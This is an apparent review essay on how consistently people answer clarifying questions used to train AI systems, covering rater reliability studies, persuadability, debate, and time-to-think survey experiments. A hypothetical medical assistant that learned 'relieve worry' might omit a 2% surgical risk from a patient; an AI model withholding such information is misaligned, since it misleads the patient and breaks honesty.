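# Deliberation, explanation and argument as aids to stable human judgments

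## Why people answer clarifying questions inconsistently

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Much of it works by asking people. Raters are people whose answers train, correct or evaluate an AI system. A rater picks the better of two outputs or scores a single output, and training pushes the system towards whatever raters favoured. The method assumes that an answer records something the rater actually thinks. Survey researchers have had reason to doubt this since the 1940s, because many people answer the same question differently when asked it twice.

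Psychologists, political scientists and AI researchers have tried to make people's answers more consistent by giving them more time, background facts, a look at the consequences, an explanation, or arguments from opposing sides before they answer. Such help can make a judgment more stable, but it can also let whoever wrote the explanation determine the judgment. A study therefore has to measure whether answers are stable separately from whether they follow the merits of the case or the skill of the persuader.

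### Two goals that fit the same training

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, collecting the coin almost always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The mistake became apparent only later, when reaching the end no longer meant collecting the coin.

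*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the condition exactly. Let U be the goal the designers intend and Ũ some other goal. Training is ambiguous between the two if, in every situation it covers, exactly the same ways of acting are best under both. More training of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity, and the finished system may pursue Ũ as soon as it meets a situation that training did not cover.

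In a hypothetical case, a hospital trains a medical assistant on thousands of conversations in which patients received full information and went home calmer. In all of them, an assistant trying to relieve worry would say the same things as one trying to inform fully. Then an anxious patient asks about an operation that carries a 2% risk of a lasting complication. The assistant should mention the risk if its goal is to inform fully, but leave it out if its goal is to relieve worry.

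Once engineers have found cases like this one, where the goals disagree, they can train a system on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such cases "distinguishing" and develops a way to train on them, but the method requires a reliable signal in favour of the true goal in those cases. For the medical assistant, that signal has to come from a person, so the assistant asks a rater whether it should mention the 2% risk. This is a disambiguating query, a question put to a person to decide between two or more goals that fit the system's training equally well.

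The answer to a useful clarifying question depends on which goal the person has. Asking whether to tell the patient that the wound is healing well would teach the assistant nothing, because the answer is yes under both goals. The person must also be able to answer the question. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a study of robots that learn from people's choices, showed that the question that would in theory rule out the most wrong hypotheses can offer two options that a person cannot tell apart. The person then guesses, and the robot treats the guess as information about what they prefer.

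Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, added a short explanation to each query. Their robot had to carry a mug of coffee, and its training had left one aspect of the task unclear, such as how far to stay from a person. Twelve participants chose between pairs of movements, and the robot inferred the goal better when it first named the unclear aspect and asked them to attend to it. The experimenters had given participants the goal, so the study tested how accurately people convey a known aim and did not test how they decide what they want. Some participants also disliked being asked to focus on one aspect, and one did not know how much weight to give it against the others. In simulations with a single neglected aspect, the benefit of the explanation peaked after a few questions and then shrank, because answers about that aspect did not show how to balance it with the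 rest. A medical assistant that asked raters to concentrate on the patient's worry would similarly learn a good deal about worry but little about what to do when worry and honesty conflict.

### How often the same person answers differently

Test-retest stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured it for a moral choice in which participants decided which of two hypothetical patients would get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and the number of past violent crimes. Each session had 60 such choices. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients' places shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis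 covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart.

For each repeated choice, the researchers defined a participant's usual answer as the patient they picked at least half the time, and counted departures from it. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts split evenly or when their own record suggested the choice was a close call. Clarifying questions tend to involve close calls, because a system asks them when two reasonable goals conflict.

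A rater who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time will contradict herself more often than that when asked the same question twice. Suppose her usual answer is "mention the risk". The chance that she says yes and then no is 0.8 × 0.2, and the chance that she says no and then yes is the same, so an assistant that asked her twice would get different instructions 32% of the time. Pure guessing would produce a departure rate below 50% on this measure, because whichever patient was chosen more often counts as the usual answer. Over six to ten repetitions, a coin flip would depart from that answer only about 34% to 38% of the time. A 20% departure rate is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

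Slower answers were also somewhat less stable, even after the analysis allowed for difficulty. This correlation does not show that extra time makes people less stable, because participants took as long as they liked, and someone torn between two patients will both hesitate and change their answers. The pattern was also not uniform. The participants who were least steady in every respect answered faster than another group whose answers changed but whose general way of deciding stayed the same. Determining the effect of time would require an experiment that assigns people more or less time to answer.

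Other studies found similar rates of inconsistency with quite different questions. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, repeated two-option questions within a single survey, with a few distracting questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents gave two different answers. If all respondents were equally inconsistent, each would depart from their usual answer about 13% of the time, well inside the range from the kidney study. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate dilemmas in which one person dies so that five can live, then rate them again about a week later. On average, 14% of the ratings switched sides of the scale.

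People are no more consistent when they judge AI output. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge pairs of chatbot answers to their own queries, then judge the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, but the pattern fits the kidney study, where weak preferences were also the most likely to change.

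### What an unstable answer contains

Two older lines of research explain how a person can give an answer without holding a settled view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared survey answers that the same people had given at different times and found that, on several issues, the earlier answer hardly predicted the later one. Many respondents seemed to have non-attitudes, meaning that they had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different case, in which people care about a question but have no ready-made ranking of the options. They then form a constructed preference, which they put together while answering, based on whatever stands out at the time.

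Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied both ideas to AI training and sorted raters' answers into four types. Any of the four could produce a "yes" to the medical assistant's question. A non-attitude carries no information about values, because the rater has no view and clicks "yes" to get through the batch. A constructed preference carries some information, but the rater who says "yes" after a sentence about patients' rights would have said "no" after one about a sleepless night. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, as when the rater thinks the question is whether 2% is the correct figure. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, although even that may not be fully settled.

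A single answer is not enough to identify the kind of fault behind it, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and comparing answers to several items that involve the same value. The first measures test-retest stability. The others assess internal consistency, meaning whether a person's answers to related questions fit together. A rater is internally inconsistent if she would mention a 2% risk but not a "98% chance that all goes well", or if she prefers telling the patient to handing over a leaflet, the leaflet to silence, and silence to telling. These checks cannot detect a consistent misunderstanding. A rater who has always taken "inform fully" to mean "answer whatever the patient asks" will answer consistently, even though that is not the intended goal.

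They then searched two existing collections for conflicts: PRISM, which holds people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. A pair of similar items counted as a conflict if one rater's scores for them differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Conflicts made up 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, but both figures are uncertain. A robustness check that included many more PRISM pairs gave a rate of about 54%, and four of the seven prompt pairs from PluriHarms differ in substance, so some of the gaps were justified. The three pairs that differ only in wording are a cleaner test, and 17% of the ratings for them were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave a score of 100 to one phrasing of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

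The researchers also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater scored the same exchange more than once and gave it different scores. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these proportions don't apply to raters' answers in general. They also sorted the cases using their own view of which exchanges a person could plausibly care about.

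When a rater answers the same question differently on Monday and Thursday, what the query's designer should do depends on why the answers differ. The difference may be random error: the rater leans towards mentioning the risk, but on Thursday she was tired. Such errors fall on both sides, so they cancel out as more answers are collected. The difference may also come from the wording. If "lasting complication" frightens people into one answer, asking a hundred more raters will produce a precise average that is still wrong, and the designer has to vary the wording to notice. Even paraphrasing the instructions can affect how well raters agree with one another. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and its own test with ten annotators found a change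 of similar size.

The rater may also have changed her mind, in which case averaging the two answers would discard the better one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this by asking their participants a third time. A view revised for a reason should last, but people who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first and second rounds were more likely than others to switch again. Participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals. So most changes over a week without any help look like noise. Counting reversals can't settle what makes a change of mind legitimate.

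Jenke and King doubt that missing opinions or bad questions explain most of the instability. In four experiments they compared older survey questions with versions that experts had improved, and the improvements did not significantly change how often people contradicted themselves. They attribute a large part of the instability to people's intrinsic randomness, which remains even when the respondent has a view and the question is clear. If the randomness is intrinsic, giving raters background and explanations will make their answers only a little more consistent, and it would be easier to ask them more often. If raters instead construct their answers on the spot, showing them the same considerations each time could make their answers much more consistent, but whoever chose those considerations would influence the answers.

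### What one answer is worth

Suppose the medical assistant initially assigns a 50% probability to each of two goals, "relieve worry" and "inform fully", and raters point to the right goal 85% of the time. If one rater says "mention it", the assistant should raise the probability of "inform fully" to 85%, because that answer is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as likely if "inform fully" is the right goal as if "relieve worry" is.

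Now suppose three raters answer independently and agree. The factor of 5.7 applies three times, giving about 182, or a confidence of about 99.5%. Asking two more questions has reduced the chance of error from 15% to roughly half a percent.

The gain depends on the raters answering independently. If all three first read the same explanation and it swayed them the same way, their matching answers may be no better evidence than one answer. The assistant would then be justified in only 85% confidence while believing it had 99.5%. Even a one-in-five chance that the explanation reduces their answers to a single answer lowers the justified confidence to about 95%, assuming the raters are otherwise independent. The risk of error is then more than eight times what the assistant supposes. If the explanation would have led the raters to answer "mention it" whichever goal was right, their answers provide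 no evidence about which goal is right.

This last danger is persuadability, the extent to which an answer depends on which side was argued, or how skilfully, rather than on the merits. Persuadability can rise even as answers become more stable. For example, a leaflet that frightens every reader in the same way will make raters more consistent from one week to the next.

Errors can also lean in the same direction when raters are given no explanation. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into a more and a less consistent half, the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be because scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary, so raters who give high scores look more consistent. Still, a system that treats inconsistent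 answers as random noise around the truth could end up with a more permissive standard than its more consistent raters hold.

### Help before the answer

Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that if an AI system learns values by asking people questions, its quality depends on how people judge. Progress in machine learning won't settle how people judge, so someone has to run experiments on people. Irving and Askell expected direct answers to go wrong because people judge quickly and with bias, lack specialist knowledge, and have limited ability to reason. They suggested that asking which option a person prefers "in light of argument S" might draw out a better answer than asking only which option the person prefers.

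The aids that researchers have since tested correspond roughly to these weaknesses. Extra time lets the rater get past a first reaction, as when the assistant asks today and takes the answer tomorrow. Background information covers what a layperson does not know, such as what the complication is and whether doctors can treat it. A description of consequences shows what follows from each answer, for example how a patient fares after learning of the risk only once the complication has occurred. An explanation gives a reason for one answer. Opposing arguments give the best case for mentioning the risk and the best case for leaving it out.

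Some procedures combine several aids. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts. In debate, a procedure that AI researchers proposed in 2018, two advisors argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for an assigned answer. That answer is usually correct in half the cases, so the judge cannot simply trust the advisor.

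Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once somebody points it out would reach answers beyond her unaided ability, while a judge who enjoys having her biases confirmed would end up further from the truth than before. They called the idea of a threshold between these two outcomes an intuition, and they did not know which side of it most people fall on. Adding more judges does not remove the problem because, as they noted, majority voting improves judgments that are slightly better than chance and worsens those that are slightly worse than chance.

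To find out whether an aid helps, an experimenter needs an answer key, meaning an independent record of the correct answers. Factual questions can have one. For example, a surgeon can say whether a complication requires a second operation. The experimenter can then measure two rates. The beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after the aid, and the harmful revision rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 raters are right at the start, and an explanation corrects 20 of the 40 who were wrong but misleads 15 of the 60 who were right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, even though a quarter of the raters who were initially right are now wrong. When raters make this kind of error by accepting an AI system's wrong advice, it is called overreliance.

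There is no answer key for whether the assistant should mention the 2% risk, or for most other value questions. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, then moving towards questions of value. An experimenter can still test how easily raters are persuaded on the value question itself. Half the raters would read an explanation that begins with the patient's right to know, and the other half would read an equally accurate one that begins with the harm of needless fear. If the first group says "mention it" and the second says "leave it out", the assistant has learned very little about which goal the raters want it to pursue, because their answers depended on which explanation they read.

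## A night to think: vaccine surveys in four countries

Slower answers were somewhat less stable in the kidney study, but participants there set their own pace. Economists have run experiments in which the researcher decides who gets extra time, though their aim was to improve estimates of demand for products not yet on sale. They estimate this demand by describing a product to people and asking whether they would buy it at a given price. The interviewer usually does both in a single visit, which leaves people a few minutes to form a view about something they may never have considered. Some economists wondered whether giving people a night to think would produce better answers.

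### Six cards in Hue

For *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines* (2007), Cook, Whittington and colleagues interviewed 400 adults in Hue, central Vietnam. Each person was given six cards, each showing two vaccines, and could pick one or neither from each card. The vaccines differed in the disease they prevented, price (33 cents to $12.90), effectiveness (50%, 70% or 99%) and how long protection lasted (3 or 20 years). Half the respondents answered during the interview. The other half heard the same explanation, practised on one card, kept the six cards overnight and answered the next day. Nobody told them how to think about the choices, for instance by asking them to analyse their reasons.

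The researchers designed the cards so that some answers would contradict others. A woman makes a stability error if she picks a vaccine when she could have had another one or none, but picks "neither" when the same vaccine appears on a later card. A monotonicity error implies that she prefers to pay more for the same thing. If two vaccines differ only in price, she makes this error by choosing a third vaccine over the cheaper one, then choosing the more expensive one over the third. A transitivity error is a cycle, in which she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

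These are all tests of internal consistency. Even the stability test compares answers from one set of cards, so it does not measure test-retest stability. The people who had answered on the spot did get a chance to revise overnight, so there are three sets of results:

| People making each error, out of 200 | Any error | Stability | Monotonicity | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 22 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
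| Same people, after revising | 18 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Answered overnight | 14 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The share of people who made any error was 11% without a night to think and 7% with one, which is weak evidence that the night helped. If it made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large in the direction the researchers expected about 8% of the time (a one-tailed test), and a gap this large in either direction roughly twice as often. The data are compatible with anything from a slight rise in errors to a fall of nearly ten percentage points.

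About half the respondents, 104 of those who answered at once and 101 of those who answered overnight, gave answers that the tests could not check. Somebody who refuses every vaccine, or always takes the one against cholera, never gives two answers that conflict. When Cook and colleagues left these people out, the error rates were 22% for those who answered at once and 13% for those who answered overnight, and the one-tailed probability fell to 5%. It isn't clear that leaving them out is right, since some may have cared about only one thing while others used a simple rule to save effort. Thirty-seven people in the first group and 56 in the overnight group refused every vaccine, and the tests can't show whether they held a considered view or just wanted to finish.

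Besides having more time, the overnight group could lay the six cards side by side and make their answers consistent. This would reduce errors without making anyone more likely to give the same answers a month later. The groups were also not perfectly comparable, because interviewers finished all the same-day interviews before starting the overnight ones, and 26% of the same-day group had been to university, compared with 11% of the overnight group. Better-educated respondents made fewer errors, so this imbalance probably hid some of the benefit of extra time.

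### The answers moved as well

Time to think had a much larger effect on what people said they would buy. On 16 of the 18 different cards, a larger share of the overnight group chose neither vaccine. Median willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would still buy, was about half as high in the overnight group. For a cholera vaccine that was 99% effective for three years, the median was $13.30 among those who answered at once and $5.89 among those who waited. The higher figure is about a seventh of the typical household's monthly income. Differences in schooling cannot account for the gap, since even university-educated people in the overnight group had a median of about $7.

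Fewer careless answers would not explain the drop in willingness to pay. The researchers' model can estimate the weight people give to each feature of a vaccine, β, only when multiplied by a factor, σ, that grows as choices become less random. The overnight group's choices depended more strongly on price, which could mean either that they cared more about price or that they chose less erratically. But willingness to pay is the weight on a feature divided by the weight on price, so σ cancels out. The night must have changed the relative weight that people gave to money and protection.

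The cards may have exaggerated the change in Hue. The interviewer meant each of the six cards as a separate choice, but a respondent with all of them in front of her could pick the best of the twelve vaccines and refuse the rest. *Giving Stated Preference Respondents "Time to Think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) compares the Hue results with those of three similar experiments, in Kolkata in India, Beira in Mozambique and Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. In Kolkata and Matlab, respondents had no set of cards to compare, because they were asked only whether they would buy one vaccine at one randomly chosen price. The overnight groups took home a card listing things to consider, such as their income and their risk of disease, and learned the price only the next day.

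Time to think also reduced what people would pay to vaccinate themselves, by an average of 41% across the four countries. The average was 36% without one odd estimate from Hue, where the value of a weak cholera vaccine dropped from $1.90 to just below zero. Many of the separate comparisons are too small to be convincing. The difference in the share saying "yes" was statistically significant at only two of 20 combinations of place, vaccine and price. But the share was lower with time to think in 16 of the 20, and time to think reduced demand in every model that adjusted for respondents' characteristics. Even at 22 cents in Kolkata, 82% of those who waited would buy the cholera vaccine, compared with 89% of those who answered at once.

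People who had waited were often more certain. In Kolkata, 86% of them felt "very certain" about the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of those who answered at once, but there was no such difference for typhoid. In Kolkata and Beira, the gap also narrowed between the highest price people were sure they would pay and the lowest price they were sure they would refuse.

Dale Whittington and colleagues reported the effect before the vaccine studies, in a 1992 paper on water supply in Anambra State, Nigeria. A night to think lowered average willingness to pay by about 37% for public taps and 32% for private connections. A later study of sanitation in the Philippines, which Cook, Jeuland and colleagues also describe, bears more directly on persuadability. Interviewers opened the bidding at different prices, and people who had to answer at once offered more when the opening price was higher. This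 effect disappeared among people who had a night to think. The opening price is not evidence of what a toilet is worth, so time made answers less dependent on how the interviewer put the question. A study in Ghana, however, found no robust effect of time on what people would pay.

### What happens overnight

Cook, Jeuland and colleagues list seven ways in which a night to think could change an answer, and several may work at once. A person may say "yes" to please the interviewer and find it easier to say "no" once the interviewer has left. She may also have heard about nothing but cholera for half an hour and remember her other bills only in the evening. A study of reef protection in the Philippines fits both explanations: when interviewers left the questionnaire for people to fill in alone, willingness to pay was about half what it was face to face. But leaving the form behind both removes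 the interviewer and gives people more time, so we can't tell their effects apart.

People may also use the night to give the question more attention, look things up, or discover a preference they did not have when the interviewer arrived. Looking things up can't have mattered much, because only 6% of respondents in Kolkata and 2% in Hue used outside information. Discovering a preference is close to what Slovic called constructing one, except that the person does it at home over an evening, with household expenses in mind, rather than during a conversation about disease. The greater certainty in Kolkata fits this account, although people might equally feel surer of their answer after hearing a spouse agree.

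Across the four sites, 69% of the respondents who had the night to think consulted a member of their household. In Hue, the overnight group spent an average of 37 minutes on the cards, and 47% discussed them with a spouse, though only 4% talked to anyone outside the household. In Kolkata, the interviewers had suggested discussing the decision at home. Time to think therefore often included a family conversation, and the answer may be the household's more than the respondent's. That may be the answer the researcher wants for a vaccine that the household would pay for, but it is less clearly so when a rater takes home the question about the 2% risk and adopts her husband's opinion.

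However, conversation does not seem to have caused the fall in demand. People who had discussed the vaccine tended, if anything, to want it more, and when the researchers excluded them, demand was still lower among respondents given time to think. This evidence is suggestive at best, because respondents chose whether to discuss the vaccine. Neighbours might also have compared the prices they had heard and agreed on answers that served their interests, but group interviews after the Nigerian experiment found no sign of this.

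Within the overnight groups, people who reported spending more minutes on the decision did not report significantly lower demand. If careful reflection lowered demand, one would expect some relationship between the two, although a person who finds the choice easy may need only five minutes to reach a sound answer. The finding is at least as consistent with an effect of the interviewer's absence as with an effect of reflection.

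### A week to think, in company and alone

Certainty did not rise in a Scottish experiment that combined time with group discussion. MacMillan, Philip and colleagues (2002), in *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation*, invited 52 people to group meetings they called a "market stall". Groups of four to eight met for an hour, received information about wild geese and the damage they do to crops, questioned a moderator and wrote down privately how much extra tax they would pay for conservation. They kept a diary for a week, talked to family and friends if they wished, and then met and answered again. Other people answered the same questions in ordinary interviews at home.

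Over the week, 37% of the market-stall participants changed the highest amount they would definitely pay. Because 20% went up and 17% went down, the average rose only from £3.67 to £4.49 a year. The averages alone would have made opinion look settled. Philip and MacMillan (2005), in *Exploring Values, Context and Perceptions in Contingent Valuation Studies*, also found little overall change when they used the method with 71 people in and around Aberdeen. Support for returning beavers to Scotland was 73% at the meeting and 72% a week later, but these figures don't show how many individuals had switched.

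The average among people interviewed at home about the geese was far higher, at £15.29. Most of that gap was already there at the end of the first meeting, before anyone had a week to think, so it must come from the information, the discussion, the sealed envelopes or the kind of person who agrees to attend. The market-stall participants were also less certain. In the home interviews, 75% of responses to the proposed amounts were a definite "yes" or "no", compared with 55% at the first meeting and 64% at the second. Hearing about a problem in detail seems to have made people less sure, and they regained some confidence over the following week. Their answers were nevertheless more consistent with what else they had reported about themselves. Household size, attitudes to wildlife and similar facts explained about 37% of the variation in their answers at the second meeting, compared with 17%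 in the interviews.

*Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health* (Veldwijk, Viberg Johansson and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in Sweden that gives better evidence about the effect of time to think without group discussion. The researchers asked people aged 50 to 64 which disease risks they would want to hear about if a genetic test found them by chance. The diseases varied in severity, in the probability that a carrier would fall ill, and in whether anything could prevent them. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer at once or after seven days, and analysed the answers of 613 people, 346 who answered at once and 267 who waited. Those who waited chose more consistently, and their predicted interest in receiving results was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower in the scenarios the researchers examined.

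The week appears to have helped people mainly to understand the question. Among those who answered at once, the researchers identified a group, about 34% of the sample, who preferred to hear about unlikely diseases over likely ones, and about diseases that nothing could prevent. They suspect that these people had instead answered the question of which disease they would rather have. No such group appeared among those who had waited, 72% of whom had read the information again. Asking people how sure they were would not have exposed the mistake, since average certainty was 5.5 out of 7 both for those who answered at once and for those who waited.

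Dropout may explain part of this improvement. Of the 381 people who began the version with a week's wait, 94 did not return. They resembled the others in age, education and health, but they may have been less attentive. If all of them would have misread the question, their departure alone would have cut the confused group from 34% to about 13%. That assumption is extreme, and even then some confused people would have remained, so the week probably did some good.

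### Was the second answer better?

A lower stated price is a correction only if it is closer to what people would actually pay. There is some reason to expect this, because people tend to say they would buy more than they do. In one comparison of real and hypothetical purchases of a diabetes programme, counting only the buyers who were "absolutely sure" removed nearly all of the exaggeration. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues suspected that a night to think also removes exaggeration, but they could not check because they had no real vaccine to sell. In their data, time to think still had an effect after uncertain respondents were dropped, which suggests that it does more than remove half-hearted answers.

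Tilley, Logar and Günther were able to make the check in *The Effect of Giving Respondents Time to Think in a Choice Experiment* (2017). The city government around Durban, South Africa, had built toilets that separate urine, but many rural households were not using them. The researchers asked 803 people what payment they would accept for carrying a 20-litre container of urine to a collection point, and gave a randomly chosen 177 of them a day to think. They expected the people given the extra day to realise how heavy the work was and ask for more, but those people asked for less. For a 30-minute walk with weekly payment in cash, the estimated average was 0.24 rand with the extra day and 1.71 rand without it.

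The researchers then made real offers to 145 of the households. Although the real walk took only about 15 minutes on average, nobody took part for 5 rand, 48% did for 10 rand, and 74% did for 20 rand. Both groups had greatly overestimated their willingness, and the people who had slept on it overestimated more. The difference between the two groups' survey estimates for that walk was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the extra day did not make people's predictions more accurate and may have made them less accurate. Time to think also lowered the sums people named in the vaccine surveys, but a lower sum there probably meant that people were exaggerating their willingness less, while in South Africa it meant they were exaggerating it more.

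Still, people who had a day to think gave weight to the length of the walk and clearly preferred cash to groceries, while those who answered at once showed neither pattern. Tilley and colleagues judged that the first group had been right about the importance of both, and they used those preferences to design the real programme, but they could not use the price. Similarly, a rater who sleeps on the question about the 2% risk might better understand what bears on it, such as whether the patient could still choose another treatment, but be no closer to knowing what she would want if she were the patient.

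## Giving reasons before rating

The people in Hue had a night to think, but nobody told them what to think about. Psychologists have also studied what happens when people are told to work out why they like or dislike something before they rate it. In some experiments, people who looked for reasons gave less stable answers than people who went by their first impression. One might expect the opposite, because a reason found one day should still be available a few days later.

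### The same items 50 minutes later

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, had 32 students rate the attractiveness of 12 Chinese characters and then, about 50 minutes later, rate a second set of 12. Eight characters appeared in both sets, and the researchers added the others to make earlier answers harder to remember. They told half the students that, according to new research, people judge more accurately when they think very hard and look for clear reasons. They told the other half that people judge more accurately when they follow a gut feeling, so each group believed it was using the better method.

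The students marked their ratings on a 100-millimetre line without numbers, which the researchers converted to a 50-point scale. The inconsistency score is the average distance between a student's two ratings of the same character, so 0 means perfect consistency. In millimetres, the marks moved by about 16 among students who looked for reasons and about 12 among the others. Three more experiments compared the same two instructions with other items:

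| Items rated | People | Score after looking for reasons | Score after first impression | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 | 0.05 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 0.05 |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 | 0.03 |
| Apartments with nine facts each | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 | 0.04 |
| Apartments with three facts each | the same 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 | not significant |

Among the 60 jellybean tasters, a third group received no instructions on how to judge. Their score was 3.44, close to the first-impression group's. This suggests that looking for reasons made people less consistent, rather than that trusting a first impression made them more consistent.

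Less consistent ratings might be acceptable if they were more accurate, and the paintings allowed a rough check of accuracy. Four came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and four from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Students overall rated the Museum of Modern Art paintings higher, but those who looked for reasons did not separate the two kinds any better. The gap between their average ratings of the two kinds was 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 points for those who followed their first impression, although the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of either kind.

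### What comes to mind

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis explain the result with the psychologist Timothy Wilson's idea that people normally weigh many features of a thing without naming them. When they have to find reasons, they focus on features that are easy to notice and put into words, and then give those features more weight.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had rated. Some students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university subject. The correlation between the students' and the experts' rankings was 0.11 for those who gave reasons and 0.55 for the others, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Both analysing their reasons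 and evaluating every attribute of every course moved their choices away from expert opinion. Evaluating every attribute led students to see less difference between the courses, so it seems to have worked differently from giving reasons.

Expert opinion is a poor standard for judging the students' ratings, since a student who enjoys the cheap jam has not made a mistake. Another weakness is that most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they had to explain tastes they were already forgetting. According to The MIT Press Reader, five students in an early version of the experiment wrote about each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to show that the timing made the difference.

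Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) compared people's choices with their own later opinions. Participants picked an art poster to take home, and those who had first listed reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. The researchers accepted that changing one's mind after reflection is not harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. But the lower satisfaction later suggests that these people had chosen badly.

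This does not explain inconsistency, because a person can weigh things badly in the same way every time. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis imagine somebody who judges apartments only by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen. Her criterion is silly, but as long as she counts correctly, she will always reach the same verdict. Reasons would make her inconsistent only if they changed from one occasion to the next.

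*Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments* (Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone, 1996) found that people who thought about their reasons before rating each face weighted its features more variably. A crooked nose, for example, might count heavily against one face and hardly matter for the next. Participants rated 64 cartoon faces that combined six features, such as a straight or crooked nose, and in a second study 60 yearbook photographs. The researchers used each person's ratings to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature.

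If this explanation is right, giving reasons should make ratings less consistent when there are more facts to weigh, as happened with the apartments. Suppose a person can attend to only three facts at a time. With three facts about an apartment, she considers the same ones on both occasions. With nine, she might consider any of 84 sets of three, and if chance decides which, her second set will share an average of only one fact with her first. Real attention is less random, but the same tendency would produce the pattern in the data.

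In their fifth experiment, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis had 93 participants think hard about Chinese characters and varied the number of criteria they used. Those who judged the characters only by symmetry scored 5.61 for inconsistency, those who chose their own reasons scored 6.83, and those who had to consider five listed features scored 7.25. The groups took about the same time, so the differences did not come from how long people thought. But the symmetry group was applying a criterion the experimenters had chosen, so its more consistent ratings may not have shown which characters the participants liked.

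### A few seconds of thought

These five experiments are the most direct evidence that deliberation harms consistency, but the evidence is not strong. The main p-values run from about 0.03 to 0.05, and the test of whether complexity changed the effect of deliberation gave 0.06. An experiment with an even chance of detecting a real effect typically produces a p-value around 0.05, and five such experiments would all detect it only about 3% of the time. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis may have been lucky, or the published results may leave out some experiments that failed. The two experiments with Chinese characters also show how much the score varies between samples. The same instruction to look for reasons produced a score of 7.85 in one and 6.83 in the other, a difference half as large as the effect in the first experiment.

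The "deliberation" was also very brief. Students who looked for reasons spent an average of 4.6 seconds on each character the first time, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others. The second time they spent 3.4 seconds, and with the paintings their time fell from 3.9 to 2.3 seconds. Part of the inconsistency may therefore come from comparing a fairly careful rating with a more hurried one. The inconsistency score also rises when people use more of the scale. Somebody who rates every character near the middle will look consistent without having revealed much about her taste.

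Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments. But researchers have repeatedly tested a related claim by Dijksterhuis, known as deliberation without attention. He proposed that people choose better between complex options if something distracts them before they decide, because unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought. In a well-known early experiment, participants read facts about four imaginary cars. Of those who then solved anagrams for a few minutes, 60% picked the best car. Only 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the cars did so, which is no better than guessing.

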